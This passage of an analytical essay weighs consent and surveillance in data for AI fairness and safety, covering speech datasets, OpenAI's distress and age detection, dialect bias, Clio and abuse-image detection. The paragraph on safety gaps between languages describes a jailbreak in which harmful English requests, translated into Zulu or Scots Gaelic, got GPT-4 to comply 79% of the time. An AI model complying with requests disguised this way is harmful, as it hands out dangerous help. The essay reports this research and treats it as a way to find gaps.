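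In the second project, Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, owns the recordings and decides who gets a licence. At first it offered the recordings only to researchers at historically Black institutions. That restriction does not apply to its partner Google, the company best placed to profit from the data, which can use the recordings to improve its products.

Disability organisations have a say in the Speech Accessibility Project but do not control it. They help with recruitment and review the consent process, according to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, but the university manages access to the data. Participants receive $180 in Amazon gift codes for 600 recordings. About 65 organisations use the data, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*.

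The Speech Accessibility Project has the best evidence that recordings made with consent can be used to correct a model, not only to test it. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used 415 hours of speech from 524 people and tested systems on speakers who were not in the training data. The best system without extra training got 17.8% of words wrong and the winner got 8.1% wrong, though the winner started from a different model, which may explain part of the difference. *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (Speech Accessibility Project, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison, in which a model trained on speech from people with Parkinson's was 30% more accurate on similar recordings than one that was not. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) also reports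 that Microsoft found accuracy gains of 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability.

### The CARE principles

Te Hiku's approach belongs to a movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, the view that Indigenous peoples have inherent rights to their own data, as Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* explains. The movement's best-known standard is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Scientists already had the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Those principles encourage sharing but don't address who has power over the data or who benefits from them. CARE adds four requirements:

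- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control:** They should be able to govern data about their people, lands and cultures.
- **Responsibility:** Those who use the data should show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination, including their languages and their ability to work with data themselves.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, and users should consider future harms as well as present ones.

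Under individual consent, each person recorded decides for themselves. Under CARE, a developer with 2,000 signed forms might still lack permission, because the recordings also concern people who did not sign.

The principles are harder to apply to groups without shared institutions. A tribe may have recognised leaders who can negotiate for it, but nobody can negotiate for all Black Americans or everyone with Parkinson's disease. Howard University and disability charities can represent some of their interests, though many of those people never chose them to do so. Collective control can also frustrate a member who is willing to give their recordings to any company that asks.

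### Can someone who needs the money freely agree?

An offer of many times the minimum wage can be hard for a poor person to refuse. Carrigan, Green and Rahman-Davies argue in *The revolution will not be supervised* that consent depends on the conditions in which people give it. They borrow the idea of "informed refusal" from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what stigma or penalties people face if they opt out. People who turned down Sony's offer lost only the extra income, whereas someone who rejects an app's privacy terms may lose a service they need.

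Paying less would not have made the choice freer, and excluding poor people would have left models untested on them. So poverty does not seem to invalidate consent to a project like Sony's, where the work is brief, the risks are disclosed and people can withdraw and keep their pay. Poverty is a stronger reason to doubt consent when a collector hides the purpose, as Google's contractors allegedly did in Atlanta, or when the data could cause serious harm later.

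Good pay may have led some people to submit photographs of strangers, especially older people and others for whom the vendors paid more. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then checked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people by hand, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed their images too. At the same rate, there would be over 50 similar cases among the people it didn't check. Some of them may have sent their own pictures, but the dataset could still include others who never consented.

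### Uses that nobody foresaw

People can't fully consent to a use that nobody has thought of yet. The Speech Accessibility Project recorded people to improve speech recognition, and it withholds each speaker's gender, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler* (2025) describes an attempt to use the recordings to generate speech in the voices of people whose condition affects how they speak. The researchers wanted gender labels for the 22 speakers they chose, so they had a model guess them. Their work might help people who are losing their voices, but it recreated a label the project had withheld.

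A collector can respond by restricting future uses and having someone review each new one. The Speech Accessibility Project asks for a one-page proposal before it releases data. Its agreement forbids users to identify speakers or pass the recordings on (Speech Accessibility Project, 2024). Sony prohibits using FHIBE to evaluate law-enforcement tools, which should reassure participants who share Hassein's objection to helping the police. But the ban also means that anyone auditing police software must find other faces. The British auditors supplemented their database with custody photographs.

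Such rules depend on users keeping their promises. Sony records who downloads FHIBE and why, but doesn't track what they do with it. A contract also won't stop a thief or a government that changes the law, as the United States did before the Census Bureau handed over Japanese Americans' addresses.

### What withdrawal can't reach

When someone withdraws from FHIBE or the Speech Accessibility Project, the organisers ask the dataset's users to delete that person's data, but they can't check that every copy is gone. Sony also tells FHIBE participants that withdrawal won't affect any publication or technology that others have already derived from the data.

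Deleting someone's data is more effective for test data than for training data. If a developer used your photograph to test a model, deleting the photograph leaves little more than an error rate. But if a company trained a speech model on your voice, deleting the recordings doesn't change the model. The company could leave them out the next time it trains a model from scratch. One speaker among thousands may have little influence on the model, but this is least reassuring for people with unusual speech, because models are more likely to memorise rare examples.

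Organisers can avoid some of the problem by not handing out copies. In the speech competition, the test recordings stayed on a private server and the teams sent in their models. If a speaker withdrew, the organisers would have to remove that speaker's test recordings from only one collection. The teams did receive copies of the training recordings, though.

Withdrawal can also shift the burden of being recorded to someone else. Sony promises to replace withdrawn images, where possible, with images of a person of similar age, pronouns and ancestry. In a group with nine images, one person's withdrawal could remove most of the evidence about how models treat that group, so Sony would have to find another member to record.

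Māori leaders have proposed something closer to collective withdrawal. Their framework for public-sector AI calls for the ability to leave or change a system that proves prejudiced, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*. This would stop the use of a harmful model even if nobody could remove the data from it.

### When some people refuse

If people can refuse, those who agree may differ from those who don't. Let $a$ be the share of a group that agrees, $e_A$ the model's error rate on those people, and $e_R$ its error rate on those who refuse. The group's true error rate is

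$$e = a\,e_A + (1-a)\,e_R.$$

An audit of volunteers measures only $e_A$, the model's error rate on people who agree to be recorded. If a share $a$ of the group agrees and the error rate on those who refuse is $e_R$, the audit understates the group's true error rate by $(1-a)(e_R - e_A)$. Suppose 40% agree, and the model errs on 5% of them and 15% of the others. The true error rate is 11%, but the audit finds 5%. Recording more volunteers of the same kind makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 11%.

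The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) reports that its partners put it in touch with 4,500 potential participants, of whom nearly 2,000 enrolled. Some of the rest may have been ineligible, but people who find 600 recordings exhausting may also have been less likely to join, and their speech could be the hardest to recognise. FHIBE required participants to understand English, so it left out many people in the countries it drew on most.

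Requiring consent can affect what the pictures look like as well as who appears in them. FHIBE's images are less varied than those in three comparable web collections, and people tend to be in the middle of the frame and close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues think this probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE. A developer who tested a model only on FHIBE could overestimate how well it works.

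Data taken without consent can also be biased. COCO, for example, relies on images from rich countries. Collectors who earn people's trust can persuade more of them to take part, which may be how Te Hiku gathered so much speech in ten days. Where refusal remains common, an auditor should report how many people refused and how wrong the result could be. Completely removing the bias caused by refusals would mean forcing people to take part, which would turn the audit into surveillance.

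### What volunteers reveal about everyone else

A photograph can show people who never agreed to be in it. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates in about 10% of the images. Volunteers can also reveal facts about their relatives, so Sony published only totals for family relationships among participants.

Strangers who share a trait with the volunteers are much harder to protect. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues note that a voice can reveal someone's health. To improve transcription, some teams in the speech competition also trained their models to identify a speaker's medical condition. An insurer could use similar software to look for signs of Parkinson's disease in callers who had never heard of the project. Those callers gave no data, so they have nothing to withdraw. Differential privacy wouldn't help them either, since it does little to hide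 facts about a group.

Requiring volunteers to get everyone's permission would be too strict. Medical research also studies some patients to learn about others, and if every person with Parkinson's had a veto, one refusal could deny the rest a phone that recognizes their speech. The harm to the callers comes from the insurer's use of the software, so banning that use would protect them better than stricter consent forms for the volunteers. Sony's terms forbid users to infer traits such as race or religion from FHIBE's pictures, but those terms protect only the people in the pictures. Protecting everyone else requires a law, or a body that can refuse access on the group's behalf, as Te Hiku can for the recordings it holds.

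## What happens when a safety system fails a group?

Chatbot companies run safety systems that look for users in danger, estimate which users are children, and block abusive content. When one of these systems works badly for a group, the company usually wants to read that group's messages to repair the system. But these people may be suicidal, thirteen years old, or speakers of a dialect that software mistakes for abuse, so they often have more to lose than other users when someone reads their messages.

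### Users in mental distress

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. The company said ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This failure mostly affects people who confide in the chatbot at length. To study it, a developer needs long conversations, which also reveal the most about a person.

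Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, according to the estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress and looked for those signs in real conversations. This produces many false alarms because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and that a detector with invented error rates catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so only about 12% of the people it flags are at risk. A stricter detector would expose fewer people's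 conversations to review but miss more of those in danger, so OpenAI accepts some false alarms.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's answers, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. The table shows the results on conversations OpenAI chose because they were difficult. Software graded the answers for the two middle columns, and clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o for the last column.

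| Kind of distress | Share of weekly users | Good answers, previous GPT-5 | Good answers, new GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI estimates that bad answers fell by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company wrote the standard, picked the test conversations and built the automatic grader, so the estimate mainly shows that the model moved towards OpenAI's idea of a good answer. Clinicians did prefer the new answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and neither their ratings nor OpenAI's estimate measures whether fewer people came to harm.

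Having clinicians write example answers is a less intrusive way to correct a chatbot than training it on what suicidal people wrote. But OpenAI also used real conversations, at least to find and measure the problem. It also built a test of long conversations "based on real-world scenarios", without explaining how closely they follow what users typed. The new model stayed reliable in over 95% of these conversations.

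### Reviewers, trusted contacts and the police

Software checks ChatGPT users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. When it flags a conversation, trained staff can read it and the surrounding messages, and look for patterns in the person's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). These staff have limited access and a duty of confidentiality, but users who typed something because they thought no human would see it may be mistaken.

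Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have been able to name someone for OpenAI to alert if they seem at serious risk of harming themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The chosen person must first accept an invitation. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message telling them that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat.

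The user chooses this disclosure in advance and can cancel it, so it is much easier to defend than an alert nobody asked for. But it helps only people who know about it. When NPR tried the feature in September 2026, ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user, and the voice version at first said it did not exist. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving a number. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

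NPR also describes a way to learn what such people need without searching their private chats. Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived an attempt, and asked how chatbots could help them. Participants wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. However, they already belonged to support groups, so they may be more willing to involve someone else than people who have told nobody.

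In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private, but it would refer a user who posed an imminent threat to others. One case then put pressure on the company to report more people. In June 2025 its software had flagged the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in February 2026 that staff had reviewed the account and the company had closed it. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenAI did not alert the police, because it judged that the activity fell short of its threshold, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them.

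OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for considering a police referral, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack (The Next Web, 2026). The change is voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse it. The company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It is hard to judge whether the new threshold is better without knowing how many of the people referred were dangerous.

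The distinction between self-harm and harm to others protects many distressed users from a police visit, but it can be hard to apply to someone with psychosis who describes violent thoughts. OpenAI consults mental health experts on difficult cases. Authorities can also request the content of users' data, and did so 146 times in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. If people come to expect this, some may stop confiding in the chatbot, as Grindr users stopped sharing their HIV status. The company would then have less evidence about the people it most needs to help.

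### How age prediction works

A chatbot can give children extra protection only if it can identify which users are children, and many children lie about their age. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the software uses the person's stated age, the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, and how they use ChatGPT over time. It may also consider the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

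This is proxy inference, like guessing race from a surname and address, and it has the same drawback that people get no say in how they are classified. It also can't be confined to children, because the software has to examine an account before it can tell whether a child is using it. Adults are therefore observed too, even though the protections are not for them.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a separate version of ChatGPT. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed people in it if the software classes them as under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. This version carries no advertisements and limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and the promotion of extreme dieting. Parents can link their account to their child's and receive an alert if software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, but they can't read the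 conversations.

### Children it misses and adults it misclassifies

OpenAI's software classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder in March 2026. With about 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would leave about 12 million children without the extra protection. The rate may have changed since, but OpenAI has published little for outsiders to check it. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the missing facts, including how well the company detects teenagers who give a false age and how often alerts fail to reach parents.

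OpenAI could catch more of these children by requiring less evidence to classify an account as a child's, but it would then misclassify more adults. On a service with 500 million adult users, each additional percentage point of error would put another 5 million adults in the teen version. Software that considers topics and hours of use might, for example, classify an adult who has gone back to school as a teenager.

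Adults in this position keep their accounts but lose some features until they prove their age through another company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes the pictures within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults about handing over more personal data to correct the software's mistake.

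The selfie check could also repeat the mistake. In Bell and Sagun's paper, a common image model guessed age less accurately for faces labelled Black than for those in most other groups. Persona may use much better software, but OpenAI's help page gives no error rates by group. People whose age the software gets wrong can show an identity document instead, if they have one and are willing to send it.

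Verifying your age also stops OpenAI from predicting it. People can therefore choose how they are observed. They can let software predict their age from how they use ChatGPT, or they can give another company their face or identity document. Some people don't have this choice because their accounts aren't eligible for verification.

OpenAI already uses a less intrusive approach in one area. In August 2025 it described stronger blocks on self-harm content for people who use ChatGPT without logging in, whatever their age. A company could apply its strictest protections to everyone by default and remove them for adults who verify their age. It would not need to predict anyone's age, but many more adults would have to choose between a restricted chatbot and an identity check. Default restrictions seem reasonable for self-harm instructions, which adults should not get either, but much less reasonable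 for help with a violent scene in a novel.

### Testing the protections without reading children's chats

Monitoring children is easier to justify if it protects them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the charity Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The teen version did continue to refuse explicit sexual roleplay in the tests.

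*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes an adult tester who posed as a 13-year-old on one account and talked about hurting herself for 15 minutes. Other tests lasted up to an hour. The testers invented the conversations, so they could find this failure without reading what any real child had written.

OpenAI replied that the alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent and child link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough and that none of those produced a timely alert. The only accounts that triggered alerts contained several weeks of sensitive conversations, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026).

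If alerts depend on weeks of earlier conversations, children get much less protection than parents probably expect. OpenAI can observe a child's messages throughout that period, but the parent may get no alert during the first crisis. A more sensitive system would act sooner, but it would also send more conversations to reviewers and alarm more parents unnecessarily. According to Fox News, Altman has also called it reasonable to contact the authorities about seriously suicidal young people when OpenAI can't reach their parents.

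Role-play can show that an alert failed in a particular test, but not how often alerts fail for real children, who may hint at distress, use slang the testers don't know, or drop the subject and return to it a week later. To estimate that, OpenAI would need a sample of real conversations and someone to judge them. It could limit the intrusion by reviewing a small random sample instead of every suspicious chat, but crises are so rare that the sample would contain hardly any.

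### When software mistakes a dialect for abuse

Some safety systems fail a group by flagging its members too often. The best-known evidence comes from hate speech detection. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that people who labelled tweets for training data tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those labels repeated the error and were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American.

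More tweets with the same kind of labels would not have fixed this. When Sap and colleagues told labellers that a tweet was probably in African American English, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Changing the instructions this way uses tweets the developer already has, so it doesn't require recording more Black people. It does require guessing who speaks the dialect, and the people who wrote the tweets seldom know that researchers are using them.

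Sap and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, so their figure does not describe current chatbots. But Mojarad and Tang describe quality filters that remove the dialect disproportionately often, which suggests that some software still treats it as a defect.

In a system like OpenAI's, a false flag can send a harmless conversation to human reviewers. Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations in mainstream English and 2% of those in African American English. Reviewers would then read harmless conversations in the dialect at twice the rate. Because the performance gap causes this extra surveillance, correcting it could reduce how much the group is watched, even if the correction requires some new data. OpenAI's account of its review process includes no flag rates by dialect or language, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens there.

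### Safety gaps between languages

Speakers of less common languages have had the opposite problem, with safeguards that miss danger. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used software to translate 520 harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 ெcomplied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with fewer than 1% in English. The model is obsolete, but the method is still useful because it can reveal a gap without recording any speakers. However, translated English requests cover only the dangers that English speakers thought of.

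A safety team in California may know which insults to test for in the United States but not what people in Ghana say about one another. StereoSet, a widely used test, includes seven African nationalities, but its stereotypes about them all came from people in the United States. A company could search African users' conversations for better examples. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) instead collected stereotypes by asking people.

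SAFARI is a collection of stereotypes from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Researchers at Google worked with two organisations based in the region, Mantaray and RAIN Africa, to recruit 410 people from 56 ethnic groups. Participants gave informed consent and knew their pay beforehand. Interviewers telephoned them and spoke each participant's preferred language, which suited people who had little internet access or whose language is hard to type on a standard keyboard.

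The interviewers asked each participant for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country, with no more than three about any one group. Participants also rated how offensive and how widespread each one was. The interviews produced 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages. An outsider would be unlikely to guess some of them, such as one that associates the Ewe people of Ghana with witchcraft.

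Verma and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences in which neither implied the other. For example, "The corrupt person bought a car" does not imply "The policeman bought a car". A model that infers one from the other reproduces the stereotype that policemen are corrupt. The table shows how often three of the six models did this, as a percentage, in English and in a local language.

| Country and local language | Claude Opus 4.5: English, local | GPT-5.1: English, local | Gemini 3 Pro: English, local |
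|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Swahili | 28.5, 26.9 | 22.0, 17.0 | 36.2, 38.8 |
| Ghana, Akan | 14.1, 29.5 | 9.3, 19.5 | 21.4, 34.4 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 15.8, 30.2 | 7.8, 16.8 | 18.7, 30.7 |
| South Africa, Zulu | 12.1, 17.8 | 4.5, 4.2 | 16.0, 18.6 |

Across all six models, the rate was higher in the local language in 17 of 24 comparisons. Verma and colleagues emphasise the cases where the English rate was higher, and suggest that the models may know the local language too poorly to answer meaningfully. If so, a low rate in Zulu isn't very reassuring, and the problem could grow as models learn the language. Gemini 3 Pro did have a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 in every country and both languages. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures may no longer describe their best ones.

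### What interviews can replace

SAFARI's participants repeated things that people in their country commonly say, which exposes them far less than handing over private conversations would. Interviewers and translators still handled their answers, but other developers can now use the dataset without questioning 410 more people. The benefit to the communities is still mostly potential, because Verma and colleagues used the dataset to find stereotyping but did not retrain a model to reduce it. Someone could also use the dataset to write abuse, although the researchers ask that people use it only to evaluate and improve models.

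The method itself missed people without a phone or a reliable connection, and it left out many smaller ethnic groups. Interviewers wrote the answers down in English, except those given in Swahili, and linguists translated them back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English, so a safety system trained on the translations might underestimate how offensive some insults are.

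Interviews work well for stereotypes because people can easily recall them and explain who finds them hurtful. They could also help with false flags, since speakers of African American English can explain which phrases outsiders misread. They are less useful when a safeguard fails only after hundreds of messages, because a person in crisis may not notice the failure or be able to reconstruct it later. A developer can ask survivors what would have helped, as the focus groups did, and have testers stage long conversations. If those tests miss the failure, the remaining evidence is in the conversations people had while in distress. The developer can ask those who recover for permission to use their conversations, but in some of the worst failures the person can no longer give it.

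## Does the conflict recur with red-team and misuse data?

Chatbot companies also read conversations to protect other people from the user. They look for users who want help with fraud, hacking or child abuse. Some of what they find becomes misuse data, records of harmful requests or content that developers use to train or test safeguards. They get more of this data from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix it.

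In the original dilemma, the people a developer records are supposed to benefit, because the model will make fewer mistakes on them. Misuse data mostly benefits people other than those recorded, who range from criminals to abused children.

| Who is recorded | Who benefits most | Could they consent? | Interest in not being observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An underrepresented group (the original dilemma) | The group, if the system serves it | Often, if the developer asks | Strong, especially if authorities already watch the group |
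| Users who misuse a model | Their possible victims | They accept the terms of service, but few would agree to an investigation | Weak for the misuse, ordinary for everything else they type |
| Users wrongly suspected of misuse | Other people, and themselves if false flags become rarer | They accept the same terms, but may not expect anyone to read their chats | Strong |
| Children in abuse images | Other children, and themselves if the images stop circulating | No | Extremely strong |
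| Hired testers | The model's users and people it might harm | Yes, though some may need the money | Weak, but they have a strong interest in safe work |

The conflict is weakest for people who actually misuse a model, because nobody has a right to commit fraud, for example, unobserved, even though an investigation may harm them.

### How companies find misuse

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company uses classifiers and reasoning models to judge content, compares files with known illegal ones, and takes reports from users and outsiders. Staff may then read what the software flagged. OpenAI can warn the user or restrict or close the account, and the user can appeal.

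After OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, that person used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only when the attacker's name became public. The company has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, which presumably requires keeping some information about the people it bans, including any it banned by mistake.

Company rules also forbid many legal activities. Anthropic, for example, bans the use of its chatbot Claude for political campaigning. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed before the 2024 US elections was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Someone who drafts a leaflet for a local candidate with Claude has broken the company's rules, but still has a legitimate interest in keeping their politics private.

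### How long companies keep conversations

In 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts whether it could train its models on their conversations, which it had not previously done by default. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would also help improve Claude at skills such as coding. A single setting covers both purposes, so users can't help improve the safeguards without also improving the product.

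Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the current periods for personal accounts.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps them |
|---|---|
| A conversation the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Conversations the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Feedback on an answer | 5 years |
| A conversation that software flags for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
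| The software's safety scores for a flagged conversation | Up to 7 years |

The last two periods apply whether or not the user agreed to training, so Anthropic can keep a harmless conversation for two years if its software mistakenly flags it.

OpenAI also erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them. Training practices differed more in October 2025, according to *Position* (2025). OpenAI trained on conversations from free and Plus accounts unless the user opted out. Google trained on free users' data but not on paying users' prompts, and kept Gemini chatbot activity for 18 months by default. xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on all users' data by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) adds that Google's and OpenAI's policies mentioned human review of conversations for training, so staff may read a conversation even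 when nobody suspects wrongdoing.

Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has made an exception for its most capable models, keeping customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as a state espionage campaign, is visible only across many requests. Staff can read the stored data only through a controlled process, for example after software flags something, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Some organisations can still use one of these models, Claude Fable, without retention.

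OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach to the same problem. Software looks for patterns across a business customer's requests while the customer keeps control of the content. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity but can't read the requests. The customer can investigate and choose what to share. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

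This approach protects hospitals and banks, but it would be hard to extend to personal accounts because it relies on the customer to investigate alerts, which would not work if the customer were the fraudster. For now, organisations with the power to negotiate for the strongest protection get it, while people with free accounts get much less.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio is meant to show how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. It works in six steps:

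1. A model reads each conversation and briefly describes what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio also notes facts such as the language and the number of messages.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers and groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations.
4. Another model looks at a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
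5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. Clio sorts the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries contained no private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to analyse far more conversations than its staff could read.

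Clio has much weaker privacy protections when Anthropic uses it to find misuse. Steps 3 and 5 are skipped, so even a cluster from a single account can remain in the results, and Anthropic can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see them. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service. Anthropic says it doesn't ban anyone based on a Clio cluster alone.

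This safety work counts as surveillance under the tests of refusal, control and power. Users can't refuse it without giving up their accounts, they don't control what Anthropic does with the findings, and Anthropic can ban them. That doesn't make it wrong, but privacy protections that apply only to Clio's other uses shouldn't count in its favor.

Those protections may also be weaker than Anthropic's tests suggested. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report extracting medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted on their own copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic says auditors from Imperial College London could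 not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

In the outside studies, Anthropic also passed aggregated evidence of misuse to its safeguards team. This is a mild form of function creep, because data collected for research on how people use AI also helped with enforcement.

### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Like signs of suicidal planning, serious misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people. Let $p$ be the share of users who seriously misuse the model, $t$ the share of those users whom the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of innocent users whom it flags. The probability that a flagged user is a misuser is

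$$\Pr(\text{misuse} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are misusers, and a classifier catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 misusers and about 1,000 innocent people, so 92% of those flagged are innocent. For even half of the flagged users to be misusers, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

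The average also doesn't show who these people are. Suppose 20,000 of the innocent users work in computer security, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, or 400 people, because their questions resemble a hacker's. Suppose it also flags 0.1% of the other 979,900 innocent users, or about 980 people. Security workers would then make up 2% of the innocent users but 29% of those wrongly flagged.

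Tamkin and colleagues found examples of this. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters that Anthropic's classifiers flagged often but the model rated harmless. These included people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking security-related questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how strong their characters were in combat. CVs may set off the classifiers because they contain a lot of personal information, as attempts to track someone down typically do.

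The authorities don't usually watch any of these groups, and the method could miss false flags on groups that they do watch. If the classifiers and the rating model both misclassify a dialect as abuse, as older hate speech classifiers did, their outputs will match and the cluster will look like real misuse. Clio records the language of each conversation, so Anthropic could compare false flags between languages without labelling anyone's ethnicity, but comparing dialects would again mean guessing who speaks them.

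Wrongful bans are common enough to matter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures don't give an error rate, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal and reviewers may reject some valid appeals.

Wrongly flagged users face almost the same dilemma. To stop flagging security workers, a developer needs examples of the harmless questions they ask, and the most obvious source is their own conversations. But as with speakers of a misread dialect, the correction could reduce how often reviewers read their conversations.

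### Images of abused children

Companies use two main methods to find images of child sexual abuse. One looks for images investigators have already identified. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* explains that software turns each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with codes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. The other uses a classifier to judge whether a previously unknown image shows abuse. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, including 12,614 from matching hashes and 2,018 from its classifier.

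Hash-matching is less intrusive than a classifier because it only looks for known images. A classifier has to assess every picture, and a false alarm could send a family's bath-time photograph to a stranger for review. But hash-matching can't find a child whose abuse nobody has discovered yet.

A classifier also has to learn from examples, and the most direct ones are photographs of real abuse. Britain's Child Abuse Image Database contains millions of files from police investigations, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The children could not consent, and each picture records a crime against them. Information Age reports that training software on large amounts of this material raises serious ethical and legal questions.

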